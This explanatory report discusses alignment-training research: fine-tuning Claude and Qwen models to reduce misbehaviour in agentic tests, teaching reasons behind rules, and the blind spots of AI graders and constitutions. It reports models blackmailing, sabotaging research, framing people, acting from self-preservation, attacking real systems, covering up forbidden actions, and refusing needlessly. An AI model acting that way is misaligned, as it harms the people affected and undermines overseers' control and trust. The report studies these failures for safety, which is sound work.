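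Kutasov and colleagues mainly blame a gap in the training data. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training used ordinary chats without tools. When the model had to act on its own, it seems to have fallen back on what it had learned in pretraining, including stories about rogue AI. In one test, it misbehaved more often when the AI in the scene was not called Claude, which supports this explanation.

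The researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and measured how often it misbehaved, on average, across tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. In some datasets, the AI faced situations much like those tests. In another, a user asked for advice about an ethical dilemma in which they could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and Claude discussed what to do.

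| Added training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenes like the tests, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenes, with more ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on the largest set of test-like scenes and used a twenty-eighth as much data. The advice-trained model also misbehaved least overall in a separate automated audit. Training on test-like scenes did not reduce misbehaviour in the audits.

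Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, showed a similar pattern. Anthropic trained it on such scenes, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models, which were not trained on those scenes. The models also differ in many other ways.

Claude wrote the training answers, then rewrote each one with the relevant part of the constitution in view. Without that final rewriting, training on the advice left misbehaviour at 19%, close to where it started. Reasoning also helped when the scenes resembled the tests, cutting misbehaviour from 15% to 3%. The experiment therefore supports teaching the reasons for good behaviour much more than it supports the idea that advice is a special kind of prompt.

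In another experiment, documents about the constitution combined with stories about well-behaved AI also reduced blackmail, from 65% to 19%, although the stories did not feature blackmail. A wider range of settings helped too, even when the model did not have to act in them. In a further experiment, the researchers added unneeded tools and more varied background instructions to ordinary safety chats without changing the users' requests, and test scores improved slightly faster.

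### Anthropic's own doubts about generalisation

Seven months later, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reported that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

Kutasov and colleagues' findings are compatible with this. Some of their own training generalised poorly, and although the advice data did well on three fictional tests and one audit, these cover few of the situations an agent can meet. They had applied their methods to every released model since Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 0% on the blackmail tests, but they warned that this did not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. Most of their experiments used small and medium-sized models.

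The advice experiment is good evidence for choosing between two training sets. Lindsey's assessment is a better guide to how far a developer should trust the result, because it covers behaviour outside those tests. A model that applies a principle in a new kind of test can still fail to apply it during a long technical task.

### Rules with reasons and rules with more detail

A list of rules can omit a case, and a model can twist a rule to excuse what it was going to do anyway. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tested two ways to reduce both problems. They wrote five rules and expanded them into two versions of equal length, one explaining the reasons for each rule and the other adding detailed subrules. They trained two of Alibaba's Qwen models on documents discussing each version, then on example conversations.

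Both longer versions reduced misbehaviour in tests like Anthropic's. With the bare rules, the older Qwen model misused a rule to justify harm in 20% of cases. Subrules lowered this to 12% and reasons to 2%. For the newer model, the rate fell from 6% to 2% with subrules and to zero with reasons. Reasons prevented more of this misuse than subrules did, but the experiment also supports writing more detailed rules.

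The researchers also compared their method with the supervised part of deliberative alignment. They trained the models on single chat exchanges, then tested them as agents.

| Model | Before | Reasoned examples only | Documents, then examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The older model's training on reasoned examples carried over only partly to its behavior as an agent, and documents explaining the policy made a large difference. But with much more example data, the newer model did about as well without them. The comparison leaves out deliberative alignment's reinforcement learning stage, so it does not test OpenAI's full method.

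The policy in this second comparison gave guidance on self-preservation and on protecting a goal at any cost, the motives the tests provoke. The models had to go from discussing that guidance to acting on it, but they did not have to work out a principle for a subject the policy left out. Three researchers worked on both this study and *Teaching Claude Why*, so the two are not independent.

Rules can also conflict. In Constitutional AI, the label for a pair of answers could depend on which principle the program picked. Bai and colleagues found that varying the principles made the reward model more robust, but averaging over them doesn't establish which should prevail. OpenAI's weights determine which rule prevails, at least for conflicts that appear in the examples used to fit them. Anthropic's constitution sets priorities and offers guidance on weighing helpfulness against other values,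 but leaves the model to judge how to apply both.

### Graders that share the model's blind spots

AI feedback can have the same gaps as the model it is meant to correct. Kutasov and colleagues found an example when they filtered the scenes that resembled their tests. They first used a prompted judge model to keep only answers in which the AI behaved well, which lowered misbehaviour to 15%. Filtering by scores from Anthropic's RLHF preference model worked even less well. They believe this model, like Claude, had a poor sense of how an AI should behave in such a setting.

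The gap may have come from the choice of prompts rather than from annotators, because Claude's safety data covered chats almost exclusively and Anthropic has used AI labels for harmlessness since Constitutional AI. An AI grader can also pick up assumptions from pretraining. A model asked which answer about self-harm was less harmful might well favour one with a US hotline too, since many of the texts it learned from are American. Mu and colleagues did not test this.

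Their experiments do show that rules can correct a gap once someone has found it. On a medium-sized model, they added the rules to the reward model that had learned from human ratings to favor refusing too often, and needless refusals fell by about 16 percentage points. The drop was about 10 points with a reward model trained on outdated safety data. The preference data stayed the same in both cases.

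A developer can also test a grader one proposition at a time and rewrite the instruction that causes errors. But the test set can have gaps as well. Mu and colleagues labelled 518 model-written answers for theirs, so it would miss a problem that the models did not produce and the researchers did not anticipate. OpenAI warns that moving safety checks from people to AI can amplify bias, and suggests using both.

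### Who chooses the rules

Bai and colleagues chose their principles ad hoc, for research, and wrote that a wider group should develop later ones. Mu and colleagues assume that the people concerned have already agreed on a policy, and leave open how they should reach that agreement. A small group at one company can therefore decide what counts as a needless refusal for users in many countries.

Bai and colleagues reply that a developer can't avoid choosing principles, and that comparisons only hide the choice. Anyone can read 16 sentences and object to one, whereas nobody can work out what tens of thousands of labels jointly reward by reading them. This is an advantage for instructions that annotators rarely see, because a critic can ask what the text implies for a user in Nairobi or a novelist writing about suicide before any such prompt enters training.

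However, the text of a rule does not show how a grader will interpret it. Mu and colleagues' largest and smallest graders were given the same kind of instructions, but their accuracy differed by 50 percentage points. An outsider would also need to see the grades to find out what a rule rewards in practice.
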